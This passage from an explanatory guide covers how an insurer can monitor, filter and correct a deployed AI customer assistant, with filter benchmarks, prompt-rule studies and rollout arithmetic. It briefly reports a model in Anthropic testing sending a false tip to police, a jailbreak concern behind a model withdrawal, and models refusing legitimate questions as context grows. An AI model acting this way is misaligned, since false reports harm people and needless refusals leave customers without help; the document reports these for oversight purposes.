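Hoefer reports that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, root-cause analysis and a report after the event. The insurer can make its logs tamper-resistant simply by keeping a copy that neither the assistant nor the team that runs it can edit. Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate failures that are discovered late. In another case from Anthropic's testing, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the incident by then.

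The agencies define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Near misses are valuable to the insurer because they are more common than actual losses. If only one in ten customers who received a wrong answer acted on it before somebody corrected it, an insurer that investigated only actual losses would have three cases of the leak fault to study instead of 30.

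Before agents resume work, the guidance calls for the operator to verify and strengthen containment. The insurer could turn this into conditions that it writes down before anyone is impatient to restart:

- Staff have identified a cause, or have a workaround that removes the fault in replays.
- The 30 failed conversations, replayed 20 times each, produce no more than 6 wrong answers in 600. This gives 95% confidence that the error rate on those questions is below 2%, if the replays are independent.
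- The full fixed test set shows no new problem, and now includes the failed conversations.
- Someone more senior than the duty manager approves the restart.
- Staff read every live conversation about leaks for the first two weeks.

Reading live conversations is necessary because all 600 replays come from the same 30 conversations, and new customers will ask in new ways. If the fault were still present at its old rate of 15%, there would be a 96% chance of seeing it in the first 20 live conversations, about a day's worth (1 − 0.85²⁰). After 300 conversations without an error, the upper limit on the error rate falls to about 1%.

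There is no evidence yet on whether organisations that follow the October practices handle incidents better. More suitable guidance for deployers may come later. In May, NIST planned separate recommendations on AI misuse and malfunction. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reported the findings of a meeting of more than 400 people, still listed the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

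### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

A deployer can also lose access to a model that is working well. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. It applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* reported that Fable 5 had launched publicly three days earlier.

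Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the government gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that the concern involved a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company disabled both models for every customer late that evening because it is hard to restrict use by nationality, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

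An insurer using Fable 5 would have had to handle about 63,000 conversations without it in those 19 days. Anthropic's usual 60 days' notice before retiring a model would not have helped, and neither would a version pin, a fixed test set or a good relationship with Anthropic's safety contact, because Anthropic had no choice either.

Little public evidence shows what customers did. Four days into the withdrawal, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. Their frustration doesn't show which models customers moved to, how long the move took or how well the replacements worked. The case is also a mild test of customers' dependence on a model, since few companies can have built an important service on Fable 5 in three days. Withdrawing a model that had been in use for a year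 would probably have caused much more disruption.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on the nationality of users. A company could apply such controls to its employees, but an insurer could hardly ask every visitor to its public website for proof of nationality before answering a question.

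The research firm Futurum Group, in *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model*, blamed dependence on a single vendor's hosted model with no fallback. It argued that downloadable models had started to look like a requirement for continuity. That seems too strong for the insurer. The order covered two of the most capable models, and a customer assistant doesn't need either. An older Claude model that the insurer had already tested would have been enough, and would have required no new contract or connection. A tested model from a second vendor would protect against a wider order, although an American vendor would be subject to the same export controls.

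When a withdrawn model returns, the insurer should treat it as a new version and run its own tests before switching back, because the vendor may have changed the safeguards in the meantime.

### When the deployer holds the weights

Downloaded weights avoid some of these problems. The maker can't retire the insurer's copy, so the insurer can still roll back years later if it has kept the software that ran the old version and hardware that can run it. The insurer can also find the cause of a failure more easily. It can use a hash to check that the weights haven't changed, and replay a conversation with the serving software and settings held fixed. This lets it distinguish a fault in the weights from one in the servers, which a customer of a hosted model has to ask the vendor to do.

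A downloaded model makes a poor emergency replacement if nobody has tested it. The security training company SANS describes an incident in which the defending team relied on a self-hosted open-weight model in its response and acknowledged that it had not evaluated the model for hidden behaviour. The insurer would need to run its fixed test set on such a model and practise operating it under a full day's traffic, which takes computers and skills the insurer may not otherwise need.

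Copies of a released model are permanent, which makes rollback easy but a recall difficult. If the maker discovers that the model gives dangerous advice about electricity, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it can't switch off the copies already in use or even find out who has them. The insurer may have copies on its live servers, a test machine, last month's backup and a contractor's computer. To stop the model, it needs a list of every copy and every fine-tuned model made from it. Otherwise an engineer who restores the service from a backup six months later could bring the faulty model back.

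## Correcting behaviour with input and output filters

The insurer blocked every question about leaks because it had no quicker way to stop the wrong answers. A filter could let the assistant discuss leaks and hold back only those answers that promise cover without mentioning the exclusion for gradual damage. Since a filter is separate from the main model, the insurer can write one in an afternoon, test it on the 30 failed conversations and change it the next day without the vendor's help.

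### Kinds of filter

The simplest filters are word and pattern rules, which look for things like a banned word or a 16-digit number that could be a payment card number. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's filtering system, which combines such rules with small classifiers to find personal data. IBM reports that this takes an average of about half a millisecond for a short prompt.

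A trained classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the main one, that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful. To train it to detect a new fault, the insurer has to collect and label examples of that fault. The insurer can do this even when the main model is closed, but serious errors are so rare that it would collect only about 50 examples a month.

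A language model can also act as a filter by applying a written policy, which the insurer can edit. The model may not follow the policy exactly. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models specific criteria and found that they sometimes applied broad safety habits instead, blocking requests that mentioned a harmful procedure but did not meet the criterion for blocking.

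Finally, a filter can compare an answer with trusted documents. IBM's version gave the right verdict 87.5% of the time on questions about large companies, such as who runs Apple.

| Kind | Delay | Running cost | Time to change | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and pattern rules | Under a millisecond | Almost none | Minutes | Misses other wordings; flags innocent uses of a word |
| Trained classifier | Roughly 10 to 90 milliseconds, plus any network time | Low | Days or weeks | Misses harms absent from its training; overreacts to certain words |
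| Language model with a written policy | From about 20 milliseconds for a very small model to several seconds | Up to the price of a second model call | Minutes, plus testing | Substitutes its own idea of safety for the policy |
| Comparison with documents | Depends on the search | Medium | As long as it takes to correct the documents | Finds the wrong passage, or trusts an outdated one |

Sending text to a filter over a network can take longer than the filtering. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) measured 8 to 12 milliseconds per text for a small classifier on their own server, but averages of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds for calls to Microsoft's Azure service. They also found that GPT-5-mini took almost six seconds to classify a user's intent. Running several filters at the same time reduces the delay, because the customer waits only for the slowest.

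### Before or after the model

An input filter checks the customer's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the customer sees it. Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared input and output filtering on 1,250 single questions written by annotators, many of them deliberately harmful. People judged whether each final answer was harmful and whether it was relevant.

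| Filter position | Useful answers | Harmful answers shown | Questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Input | 47.8% | 1.3% | 49.8% |
| Output | 85.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| Both | 45.8% | 1.0% | 52.1% |
| Output, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The input filter blocked half of the questions, although the model gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of them without a filter. The model already declined or safely handled most of the harmful requests. The filter positions ranked in the same order in a test on 5,654 public prompts with a different model and filter.

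In the last row, a small model rewrote each flagged answer and the filter checked the new version. Human reviewers judged all 117 rewrites that passed to be safe and relevant, and choosing and writing the new answer took about half a second on average. A separate review found that some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm had dropped the details of crisis services. Rewriting would be risky for the insurer's answers about cover, because the small model could repeat the same mistake in different words. A fixed message offering a call from staff would be safer.

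A wrong statement about cover appears only in the answer, so the insurer needs an output filter to catch it. The filter has to wait for the complete answer, so customers can no longer read the text as the model writes it, unless the insurer is willing to retract an answer they have already started reading.

Input filters are better suited to catching payment card numbers and off-topic questions. In *GAF-Guard*, Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues (2025) built an off-topic filter that scores each prompt against written criteria and passes alerts to an incident reporting tool. The filter was right 86% of the time on invented prompts about software development. A language model given no examples and asked only whether each prompt was relevant classified them all as relevant.

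### How many flags are right

Suppose the insurer's output filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each month it catches 45 of the 50 serious errors, but it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,950 harmless conversations. Only 45 of its 1,045 flags, or about 4%, are right. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, the filter would wrongly flag about 100 conversations, and 31% of its flags would be right. In general,

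share of flags that are right = (*s* × *p*) ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)),

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of conversations with a serious error, which the insurer estimates from its weighted sample. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.045%.

IBM's filter for text about self-harm shows the same effect in practice. On IBM's test data, its false-positive rate was 2%, and 96% of its flags were correct. DeLuca and colleagues then ran it on real contributions to an open-source project. The false-positive rate fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%, yet only 30% to 38% of the flags were correct, because so few contributions mentioned self-harm.

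Small tests can't confirm a very low false-positive rate. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that its filter wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless items, or 0.4%, but with so few items the true rate could be about 2%. By the rule of three, the insurer would need to run a filter on 3,000 harmless conversations without a false flag to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

### Blocking an answer or sending it to a person

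A classifier's score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold that the insurer chooses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but the filter also catches fewer errors. One filter might perform like this at two settings:

| Threshold | Serious errors caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 of 50 | 100 | 23% |
| Low | 45 of 50 | 1,000 | 4% |

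If a flag blocks the answer, every false flag leaves a customer without help. Suppose the insurer decides that one serious error does as much harm as 30 wrongly blocked answers. Blocking an answer is then worthwhile only if the chance of a serious error is above 1 in 31, or about 3%. The insurer should therefore block at the high threshold. The low threshold would catch 15 more errors but wrongly flag 900 more conversations, so only 1.6% of the extra flags would be right. Overall, 4% of the low threshold's flags are right, but that figure includes the more accurate flags that the high threshold also raises.

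If a flag sends the conversation to a person, the customer still gets an answer, and a false flag leads only to an eight-minute call. If a serious error does as much harm as 300 such calls, the insurer should send a conversation to staff whenever the chance of such an error is above about 0.3%. The low threshold is now the better choice, though it produces 1,045 calls a month, or about 140 hours of work, nearly a full-time job. The insurer could use the low threshold during the day and block at the high threshold at night, when nobody is available to take over.

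These calculations need scores that can be read as probabilities, and raw scores often can't be. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found that all six general-purpose language models in its main comparison were overconfident. Dividing each model's scores (as log-odds) by a single number, fitted to labelled examples, reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The correction doesn't change how the items rank by certainty, and that ranking determines how much human review helps. When people took over the least certain half of the items, the error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for one model but only from 32% to 25% for another. The insurer could not review half of its conversations, because that would take more than 40 people.

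### Tests of current filters

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services. Their test sets included Civil Comments, which contains open abuse in long online comments, and ToxiGen, which contains implied hatred without obvious slurs. Hu's *Safety-Flag* combines seven public test sets, with about 200 items from each. In both studies, about half the items were harmful. The table shows some of the results.

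| Filter | Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | Civil Comments | 92% | 8% |
| Amazon Comprehend | ToxiGen | 48% | 7% |
| Google Natural Language | Civil Comments | 98% | 58% |
| Google Natural Language | ToxiGen | 65% | 39% |
| Perspective (Google) | Civil Comments | 79% | 3% |
| Perspective (Google) | ToxiGen | 25% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Safety-Flag | 81% | 10% |
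| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety-Flag | 92% | 85% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Safety-Flag | 46% | 10% |

High sensitivity means little unless the false-positive rate is also known. Llama caught 92% of harmful items mainly because it flagged almost everything. Some poor results came from the threshold, which the auditors set at 0.5. For example, Perspective ranked harmful ToxiGen items above harmless ones fairly well, but it scored most of the harmful items below the threshold.

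These false-positive rates would be far too high for live use. At 10%, the insurer would wrongly flag about 10,000 conversations a month. The rates should be much lower on ordinary customer questions, because researchers fill such test sets with difficult cases. The models tested are also smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, so a current model might do better.

Dedicated filters are not reliably better than general-purpose models. Hu also tested four open dedicated filters, and each wrongly flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models did on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. *TRACE* (2026), however, compared 18 filters on a different test and found that the ShieldGemma series wrongly blocked large amounts of safe content. A deployer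 therefore can't assume from a published test that a filter will be too strict or too lenient on the deployer's own traffic.

#### Other languages

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 filters on 1,341 texts in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole) and on their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They gave each filter an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts it catches with the share of its flags that are right. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.5% in Singlish, 18.5% in Malay and under 1% in Chinese and Tamil. WildGuard, an open filter, fell from 78.9% in Singlish to 2.3% in Tamil. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a written policy, scored between 76.7% and 86.6% in all four languages.

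The team works partly for Singapore's government technology agency and was not testing its own product. However, it selected some of the texts because existing filters, including Amazon's, had misjudged them. High F1 scores are also little evidence that a filter avoids over-blocking. Since 76.6% of the texts were harmful, a filter that flagged everything would score about 87%, better than any of the 13. The very low scores are more informative, because a filter can score below 1% only by missing nearly all the harmful texts.

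A filter's scores can also depend on the language in which its policy is written. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three policy-based filters on answers to questions about asylum, using the same policy in English and in Farsi. Glider's scores differed between the two versions by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answers. FlowJudge's scores differed that much in at most 3.3% of cases, but it was generally lenient, so its consistency may not mean that it applied both versions correctly.

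#### Specialist subjects

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 2,275 items about finance, medicine and law. One harmful prompt was a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" (deductions from an asset's value to allow for risk) in asset valuations. On the prompts, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 score of 0.5%, and Azure's had 14.1%. Both services mainly check for harms such as hate, violence and sexual content, so the scores show that they were unsuited to this task.

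WildGuard scored 84.4%, and the team's own filter scored 93.3%. The comparison favours the team's filter, because similar methods produced its training data and the test, and KakaoBank, a Korean bank, funded the work. When the researchers removed the specialist examples from the filter's training data, its score on prompts fell to 85.3%. Its score on answers, which matter more to the insurer, fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. *Poly-Guard* (2025) likewise found that the strengths of 19 filters varied by subject, and that some did consistently well in finance and human resources.

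None of these tests measures whether a filter can spot a wrong statement about insurance cover. The insurer has to test that using its own confirmed failures.

### Failures that filters handle badly

Filters can miss plausible factual errors, because a filter that receives only the text cannot check whether a polite answer about a burst pipe is correct. In the Mozilla.ai test, one question was how many days an asylum seeker in Milan had to appeal. Some of the models' answers were around 15 days and others around 30, and FlowJudge approved answers as factual without any means of checking them.

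Letting a filter search for evidence helps only sometimes. *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, a follow-up from July 2026, describes a session in which 35 people compared filters with and without web search. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time, although one search revealed a factual error that the filter without search had missed. GPT-5 Nano rarely used the search tool. The insurer's filter, like the grader, needs the contract and the policy wording. If it gets last year's wording from the same faulty store as the assistant, it will probably approve the assistant's mistake.

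**Harm spread over a conversation.** A filter that checks only the latest exchange will miss a leak that the customer mentioned earlier. Giving it the whole conversation every time helps, but over ten exchanges the filter then has to process 55 exchanges (1 + 2 + … + 10) instead of 10. Hu, and Hu and colleagues, tested only single exchanges, so we can learn little from their results about long conversations.

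**Wrong actions by agents.** If the assistant opens a claim under the wrong contract, an output filter may detect the mistake only after the claim exists. The check has to run before the action and compare it with what the customer asked for. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of detecting harmful agent actions, pattern rules flagged 78% of harmless cases and a language model flagged 5.6%.

### Measuring over-blocking

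A filter can do damage by blocking a harmless question, such as how to shut off the water when a customer's kitchen is flooding at night. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for Taiwan, measures these false positives separately because they had harmed users' experience and raised maintenance costs in live use.

Hu and colleagues count every harmless question that was blocked, whichever filter blocked it. They replayed two days of real traffic, 150,454 inputs, through Microsoft's filter. With checks on both input and output, the system blocked about 224 inputs, of which about 178 were harmless questions. With the output check alone, about 140 of the 172 blocked inputs were harmless. Roughly 120 harmful answers got through in each case. Privacy rules kept people from reading the conversations, so an automatic grader labelled them. Some blocks of harmless questions may have been justified,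 because a model can give a harmful answer to a harmless question.

The insurer could read 200 randomly chosen blocked conversations each month. If the filter blocked 1,045 conversations that month and 190 of the 200 were harmless, about 990 customers didn't get an answer they should have had. The insurer should set a limit for this number, as it does for serious errors, and find out how many of those customers phoned and how many gave up.

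It should also compare groups of customers. Hartmann and colleagues found that moderation services often relied on words such as "black" or "gay" to predict hate speech, and that they wrongly flagged people arguing against it. A customer claiming for a wall that vandals had covered in anti-gay slurs would have to use those words. Chua and colleagues found that most filters treated a Singlish expression of frustration that mentions jumping onto a train track as a serious risk of self-harm.

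### Relying on the vendor's filter

The vendor's built-in filter is the easiest to use because it needs no training data or extra servers and the vendor maintains it. The vendor can also learn from abuse across many customers. A small insurer is unlikely to build a better filter for hate, violence and sexual content.

DeLuca and colleagues object that built-in filters may share the model's blind spots, are hard to adapt to a company's needs and can behave inconsistently. IBM has an interest in this argument because it builds a separate filtering system, but the point about adaptation is hard to dispute. A general filter has no rule about gradual water damage, and the vendor is unlikely to add one for a single customer. If the vendor changes its filter without notice, the filter could also start blocking more harmless questions. Hartmann and colleagues call on vendors to give better guidance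 on thresholds and be more open about their services' limitations.

The insurer should probably keep the vendor's filter for general abuse and add its own for statements about cover. Its own filter would still work if the insurer changed vendors, but would need retesting with the new model's answers. The insurer should log the two filters' decisions separately, so that it can tell which one blocked a customer, but count their false positives together. If each wrongly blocks a different 0.1% of harmless conversations, about 200 customers a month go without an answer.

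## Correcting behaviour through instructions, data, permissions and human review

A filter is meant to catch the assistant's mistakes, but it doesn't prevent them. The insurer can also change what the assistant reads, what it can do and which questions reach it. The right fix depends on the cause of the mistakes, and replaying the failed conversations helps to find that cause.

| What went wrong | Layer to change | Correction in the insurer's case | Side effect to look for |
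|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction is missing, unclear or in conflict with another | System prompt | Delete "keep answers short" | The model neglects a different instruction |
| The model read an outdated document | Data source | Fetch the wording in force on the date of the damage | The search misses the right document |
| The assistant did something harmful | Tool permissions | Let it prepare a claim but not submit one | Delays and refused legitimate requests |
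| Errors persist, and each is expensive | Human review | A claims handler approves answers about leaks | Reviewers approve wrong answers |
| The model is not good enough for the task | Use policy | Send questions about cover to staff | Longer queues |

### Instructions

The model processes the system prompt together with the customer's question, so each sentence in the prompt can shift the probabilities of the words in the answer. Staff can change the prompt in minutes. In the leak fault, deleting one sentence reduced the wrong answers from 20 to 1 in 50 replays. But staff are tempted to add a sentence after most incidents, and after two years the prompt may contain a hundred of these additions.

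In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid. A program checked each essay against every rule it was given. The table shows the share of essays that followed all their rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
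| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Sonnet 5 scored 93.8% with 10 rules. If the rules didn't affect each other, it would score about 77% with 40 (0.938⁴). It scored 24%, even though the added rules were easier on average. Following every rule is a strict standard, and lists of required words are unlike an insurer's rules, so nobody should treat 40 as a safe limit. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5, so the insurer has to test where to put its rules on the model it uses.

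Even a few instructions can interfere with each other. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, but only 20% of the time when five others were added. Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. Both models are old, but the drop is large enough that the insurer should always test a new sentence inside the full prompt.

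Models also follow instructions less accurately as conversations get longer. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a test of 50-turn conversations in which accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% with a single instruction and by more than 38% with several at once. In another test, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22 percentage points. The insurer's software could repeat the rule about gradual damage next to the customer's latest message.

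A more thorough remedy is to give the model only the instructions it needs for the current step. *Beyond IVR* (2026) tested this in 703 customer support conversations, where it improved adherence to policy enough for GPT-4o mini to outperform the more capable GPT-4o. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned company policies into flowcharts and had a second model tell the agent what to do next. The share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. For a leak, the model would first be told to ask when the water appeared, and only then to explain the cover. However, if the software mistakes a leak for a burst pipe, the model will get the wrong steps.

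Customers sometimes ask for something the system prompt forbids. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system prompt in 84.6% of such conflicts on average. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that some of its eight models favoured the system prompt and others the user, so changing the model can change which instruction is followed.

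Graders have a similar weakness. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), most judge models did worse than random guessing on examples full of such conflicts, because they tended to prefer the answer that obeyed the user over the system prompt. The insurer's grader could therefore approve an answer that gives in to an insistent customer.

### Documents and data

The assistant should take its facts about cover from the passages that the insurer's software fetches. If a passage comes from last year's policy wording, a new instruction is a poor fix, because the model may be unable to detect that the passage is out of date. The insurer has to correct the stored documents or the search that retrieves them.

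Keeping last year's wording is safer than deleting it, because a customer who reports damage from last December may still need it. The insurer can label each document with the dates on which it applied and have the search return the version in force when the damage happened. It then needs test questions about damage before and after the changeover date.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites evidence that models invent fewer statements when they retrieve text from a curated collection, with some trade-offs in the character of the answers. Giving a model far more text can make it refuse to answer. In a second experiment, Eliav's models answered questions about an invented world using documents of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, they answered at least 98% of questions about stated facts correctly, but each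 model refused more often as the text approached its limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the questions containing a false claim at 2,000 tokens and 90% of them at 128,000. Pasting every policy document into the prompt could therefore make the assistant refuse to help. The experiment did not test conflicting versions of a document, which is the problem the insurer has.

### Tool permissions and approval

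Removing the tool for submitting claims prevents a model from submitting an unwanted one, while an instruction only makes this less likely. This difference matters because models were worst at obeying restrictions on which tools to use among the system prompt rules that McCauley and colleagues tested against users' requests.

The insurer can also keep the tool but limit what it can do. The assistant could read contracts but not change them, or prepare a claim that the customer submits by pressing a button. The button should be part of the website, because a model judging consent from the chat might mistake "OK, thanks" for agreement.

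An agent should take some actions only after certain steps in the conversation, such as confirming the customer's identity. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested ways to enforce such rules on an airline's customer service agent. The table shows the share of 50 tasks that each agent handled correctly in all four attempts.

| Agent | Policy in the prompt only | Plus fixed code rules | Plus a second model that reads the conversation |
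|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code rules checked only the details of the proposed action and blocked many legitimate ones. With these rules, the Sonnet agent completed only 5 of the 26 permitted changes every time, down from 13. The second model did better because it could check whether the customer had agreed. With it, all three agents handled every forbidden request correctly, but GPT-5.4 still completed only 5 of the 26 permitted changes every time, the same as without any check. The team was testing its own system, and a difference of six percentage points is only three tasks.

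### Human review

A person who approves each answer can catch errors of any kind, including ones nobody thought to test for. But reviewers tend to trust the answer they are shown. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study in which deliberately biased AI advice lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this effect.

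A language model advised staff in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers later found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Staff kept these recommendations out of the final notes in 48 of the 115 encounters (42%), but not in the other 67. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, so a harmful recommendation in the notes does not always harm the patient.

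If the insurer's staff had to approve all 10,000 monthly answers about cover, they would see 45 serious errors, about one in every 220 answers. A reviewer who handles 100 answers a day would see one roughly every two days, and could easily get used to clicking "approve". At the Kenyan rate, the reviewers would stop 19 of the 45. That rate comes from a very different job, so the insurer should measure its own by planting known errors in the queue and removing them before they can reach a customer. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%.

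Reviewers need time to check an answer and authority to reject it. They may also do better if they read the policy and form their own view before seeing the assistant's answer, although the assistant then saves them less time.

### A narrower use policy

Of the month's 50 serious errors, 45 concerned cover. If the insurer sent all questions about cover to staff, about five serious errors a month would remain, or one in every 20,000 conversations at the current volume. No change to the prompt would have such a predictable effect, but answering the questions would take eight people.

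A cheaper option is to let the assistant show the relevant clause and explain its terms, but not tell customers whether a claim will succeed. The insurer should check how often the assistant breaks this limit, since customers can ask for a prediction in many ways. Some customers who don't get a prediction will ask a general chatbot that does not have their contract. Staff need rules too, which might allow claims handlers to use the assistant to find a clause but not to decide a claim.

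### Changing one thing at a time

A correction can cause a new failure, as Anthropic's short-answer instruction did in Claude Code. The insurer can reduce that risk with a fixed procedure:

1. Reproduce the failure and count how often it occurs, such as 20 times in 50 replays.
2. Change one thing. Give the new configuration a version number and record who approved it and what it should fix.
3. Replay the failed conversations, then test the opposite case. An assistant that has learned to mention gradual damage may start telling customers with a genuine burst pipe that they are not covered.
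4. Run the whole fixed test set and compare the results for each type of question.
5. Release the change to 5% of customers, chosen at random. Assign customers and not conversations, so that nobody gets two versions during one claim.
6. Widen the release to 25% and then to everyone, with the old configuration ready to restore.

A release to 5% of the traffic covers about 167 conversations a day. If the change ruins 2% of conversations, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first day's 167 will show it. Staff can read that many in about 14 hours. They can also compare operational measures, such as the share of customers asking for a person. If that share rises from 10% to 15%, the weekly number in this group rises from about 117 to 175, while chance alone would typically move it by about 10. But staff can learn almost nothing about serious errors from the small release, because at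 the usual rate it would contain only two or three a month.

Before step 5, the insurer can run the new configuration on copies of live questions, with the claims tool disconnected and its answers hidden from customers. This works best for the first answer in a conversation, because the customer's later messages reply to what the old version wrote.

### Checking that serious errors have fallen

Suppose the insurer wants to show that serious errors have fallen from 1 in 2,000 conversations to below 1 in 20,000. By the rule of three, to be 95% confident it would have to review 60,000 conversations and find no serious errors (3 ÷ 60,000 = 1/20,000). That means reviewing every conversation for 18 days.

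Reading all 60,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about 30 full-time reviewers for a month. Even if a repair cut the true error rate to 1 in 40,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance (e⁻¹·⁵) of passing the test with no errors. If reviewers found one error, the insurer would need about 95,000 conversations in total to support the same claim.

A grader makes the work manageable. If it catches 80% of serious errors and flags 5% of all conversations, the insurer needs 60,000 ÷ 0.8 = 75,000 conversations, or about 23 days of traffic, to make up for the errors it misses. Staff would read everything it flags, around 3,750 conversations, which would take 310 hours. These estimates depend on the 80% figure, which came from old errors and may not hold for a new type introduced by the repair.

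Live traffic also contains too few examples of rare questions. Eighteen days in June will include hardly any questions about frozen pipes. Suppose two customers a month ask about a leak from a neighbour's flat, and the assistant gets half of these questions wrong. That adds only one error in 100,000 conversations, and there is a 55% chance that none will occur in 18 days. In a targeted test, staff can ask the question 60 times in an afternoon, and zero errors would put the failure rate for that question below 5%. Targeted tests cannot replace the live sample because they cover only situations somebody thought of.

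### The Epic sepsis model, a case from history

Hospitals faced these choices years before language models became common. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic patient records, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model was a statistical formula, much simpler than a language model, but hospitals could not rebuild it. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the model did not need review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

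In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and sepsis occurred in only 12% of these. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients it identified had not received antibiotics in time.

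Epic had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, whereas the Michigan team found 63%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores produced after treatment began.

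#### What hospitals could adjust

Hospitals could change the alert threshold. EHRIntelligence reported on a study in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but made the model miss too many cases. At thresholds from 8 to 10, the model would have usefully identified only 13% to 20% of patients before clinicians acted. The underlying fault was that the score seemed to depend partly on clinicians' own suspicions, and changing the threshold could not fix that. In a later Michigan study, described in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review, accuracy was 87% over the whole stay but 53% when the researchers used only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

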